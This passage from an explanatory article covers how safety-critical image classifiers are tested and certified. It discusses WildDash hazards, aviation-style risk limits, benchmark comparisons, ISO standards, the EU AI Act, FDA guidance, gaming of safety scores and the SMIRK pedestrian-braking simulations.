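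Some of the drop probably comes from the new countries and cameras in WildDash rather than the hazards. The hazard labels allow a closer comparison. The network trained on 18,000 images scored 32.2% on images without overexposure and 17.0% on severely overexposed ones. But it scored slightly higher with severe blur (32.8%) than with none (31.0%), although Zendel and colleagues list blur among the high-impact hazards. Each group contains few of the 141 images, so small differences could be due to chance.

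The current version, WildDash 2, has 4,256 public frames, according to WildDash's website. *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) notes that the dataset targets edge cases, not a typical mix of road scenes. It can therefore reveal weaknesses, but estimating how often a program will fail on the road requires a random sample of real driving. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) recommends using both test cases chosen with HAZOP and field data collected at random. It also warns that developers who test on artificial images must show that the results hold for real ones.

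### How bad and how often

Safety engineers define risk by the severity of a failure and its probability. In aviation, the permitted failure rate depends on the severity. The flight controls of a large airliner may fail completely no more than once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause that failure.

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) compare this approach with the usual practice in machine learning. The group, mainly from French aerospace, rail and car companies and research institutes, points out that the loss a network minimises in training usually ignores how an error affects safety.

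They discuss a proposal to measure the harm of each error and minimise the average, which is the expected-cost method described earlier. But they note that this is not quite how aviation defines risk. Aviation limits failures at each level of severity separately, whereas an average can improve even when fatal failures increase, as long as minor ones fall enough.

Suppose a fatal failure counts as 1,000,000 units of harm and a minor one as 10. System A has five fatal failures per billion hours and no minor ones, so its expected harm is 0.005 units an hour. System B has one fatal failure per two billion hours and one minor failure per thousand hours, so its expected harm is 0.0105 units an hour. A has the lower expected harm, but its fatal failure rate is ten times as high as B's and exceeds the limit of one per billion hours.

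Engineers also have to convert the error rate per image into a failure rate per hour. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a detector that fails to recognise one obstacle in 1,000. It has the same test score in the city and the countryside, but it fails 0.06 times an hour (about once every 17 hours) in the city, where it meets one obstacle a minute, and once every 1,000 hours in the countryside, where it meets one an hour.

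Neither rate is close to one in a billion. Delseny and colleagues conclude that when a model errs much more often than the acceptable risk allows, engineering the model better is not enough and the system needs an independent safeguard. Volvo's own automatic braking could have been that safeguard in Tempe if it had been switched on.

In *Mitigating Risk in Neural Network Classifiers*, Alpizar Santana, Calinescu and Paterson combine severity and probability in a simpler way. They rate each possible confusion by how common the true class is, how often the classifier makes the mistake and how much harm it would do. Each factor gets one of five grades, from very low to very high, and two lookup tables combine the grades into a risk rating.

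This is easier than putting a number on the harm from every confusion, but the tables rate any very unlikely mistake as a very low risk, even if its impact is very high. A mistake that could kill someone might therefore need no further attention, whereas aviation requires the most severe failures to be the rarest.

Alpizar Santana and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10 and found nine confusions they rated too risky. Combining ten networks, including some trained to avoid particular confusions, reduced their measure of the remaining risk from 4.84 to 0.23. They did not compare this combination with ten ordinary networks combined in the same way, so it is unclear how much the risk ratings contributed.

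### Four benchmarks side by side

The table compares four benchmarks from earlier sections on the features that matter for a safety claim. The driving example is nuScenes, scored by how hard the car would have to brake.

| | MNIST | FungiCLEF 2024 | RETINA | nuScenes with braking measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of images | Handwriting of census workers and students | Mushroom finds that the public reported in Denmark | Eye photographs from the US and India | Drives in Boston and Singapore |
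| Priced errors | No | Yes, 100 for calling a poisonous mushroom edible and 1 for the reverse | No | Yes, by the braking that a miss would require |
| Rare cases | No special treatment | Many species absent from training | Severe disease, absent from training in one test | Only objects in the labelled classes |
| Distribution shift | Largely removed by mixing the writers | New species, but nearly all from the same atlas | New country and new severity | Not part of the score |
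| Abstention | Not in the standard score | "Unknown" allowed, but counted as edible in the poison cost | Yes, at many referral rates | No |
| Acceptance threshold | None | None, only a ranking | NHS minimum of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, as a reference | Danger zones for single errors, but no pass mark for a detector |

RETINA is the closest to a pass-or-fail test, because its threshold comes from a health service that would use such systems. The others can show which of two classifiers is better, but not whether either is good enough. SMIRK has clear pass marks, but its safety case covers only simulated roads.

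### What standards and laws require

Carmakers can follow two international standards on this subject. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a system is not good enough at its job, such as when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian. The standard has sections on criteria for release and on what to observe once vehicles are in use. According to Simkin (2021), it also has an annex with guidance on machine learning. The standard is current, but ISO is reviewing it.

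ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, applies to safety-related AI in production vehicles other than mopeds. The draft ISO circulated in August 2024 had sections on test data, deriving safety requirements, and choosing metrics and thresholds. Under such standards, as Borg and colleagues point out, each organisation must decide how to collect its evidence and argue that the evidence is sufficient.

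The EU's AI Act is legally binding. For AI systems that it classes as high-risk, Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider has defined in advance, which would prevent the provider from relaxing a limit after seeing the results.

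These articles do not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules, but they do cover many medical devices. The Act originally set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so developers should check the latest version of the Act for the current dates.

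In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends test data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients, with separate results for important subgroups. A company may use another approach because FDA guidance is not binding. But most such devices legally need FDA authorisation before sale, so the company still has to convince the agency that its evidence is good enough.

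### When the safety score becomes the target

Developers can raise a safety score without making their system safer. One FungiCLEF team, for instance, made sure that a poisonous label almost never became "unknown", because the contest counted "unknown" as edible.

WildDash's measure of a hazard's impact has a similar weakness. It is roughly the percentage by which a program's score falls when the hazard is severe. A program that scores 20% on every image has an impact of zero, while one that scores 60% on clear images and 40% on overexposed ones has an impact of 33%, even though it does better on both kinds of image. Anyone using the measure should therefore also look at the scores, which Zendel and colleagues publish.

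Developers can make a program safer by working on the hazards in a checklist, such as glare, but a test becomes less reliable if they fit the program to its particular images. WildDash keeps the correct answers for its benchmark images secret, and SMIRK's developers kept the human figures for their final test separate, but these precautions lose their value as developers use test results to improve their programs. If the SMIRK team retrained its networks to recognise the construction worker, it could no longer use that figure to test how SMIRK handles unfamiliar people, and would need new figures for the next test.

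### Testing the car and watching it in use

Even a perfect classifier cannot prevent every collision. After the image tests, Borg and colleagues ran 25 simulated drives in which a car was on course to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment every time, but the car still hit two of the pedestrians. In one case, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and had barely slowed down when it hit them. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s before the impact.

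Image tests can also count harmless errors as failures. If SMIRK detected a pedestrian but drew a box that overlapped too little with the true box, the test recorded a false detection, even though braking for that pedestrian would have been correct.

The team simulated drives under only 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, chosen so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, would occur at least once. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 25 successes rule out only failure rates above about 11%. The simulator also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures could have changed the results.

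Developers therefore need to keep collecting evidence after release. Zendel and colleagues planned to add hazards found in tests and real use to their checklist. Monitoring can also detect changes in how often a system meets a known hazard, for example if a carmaker begins selling city drivers a system designed for country roads.
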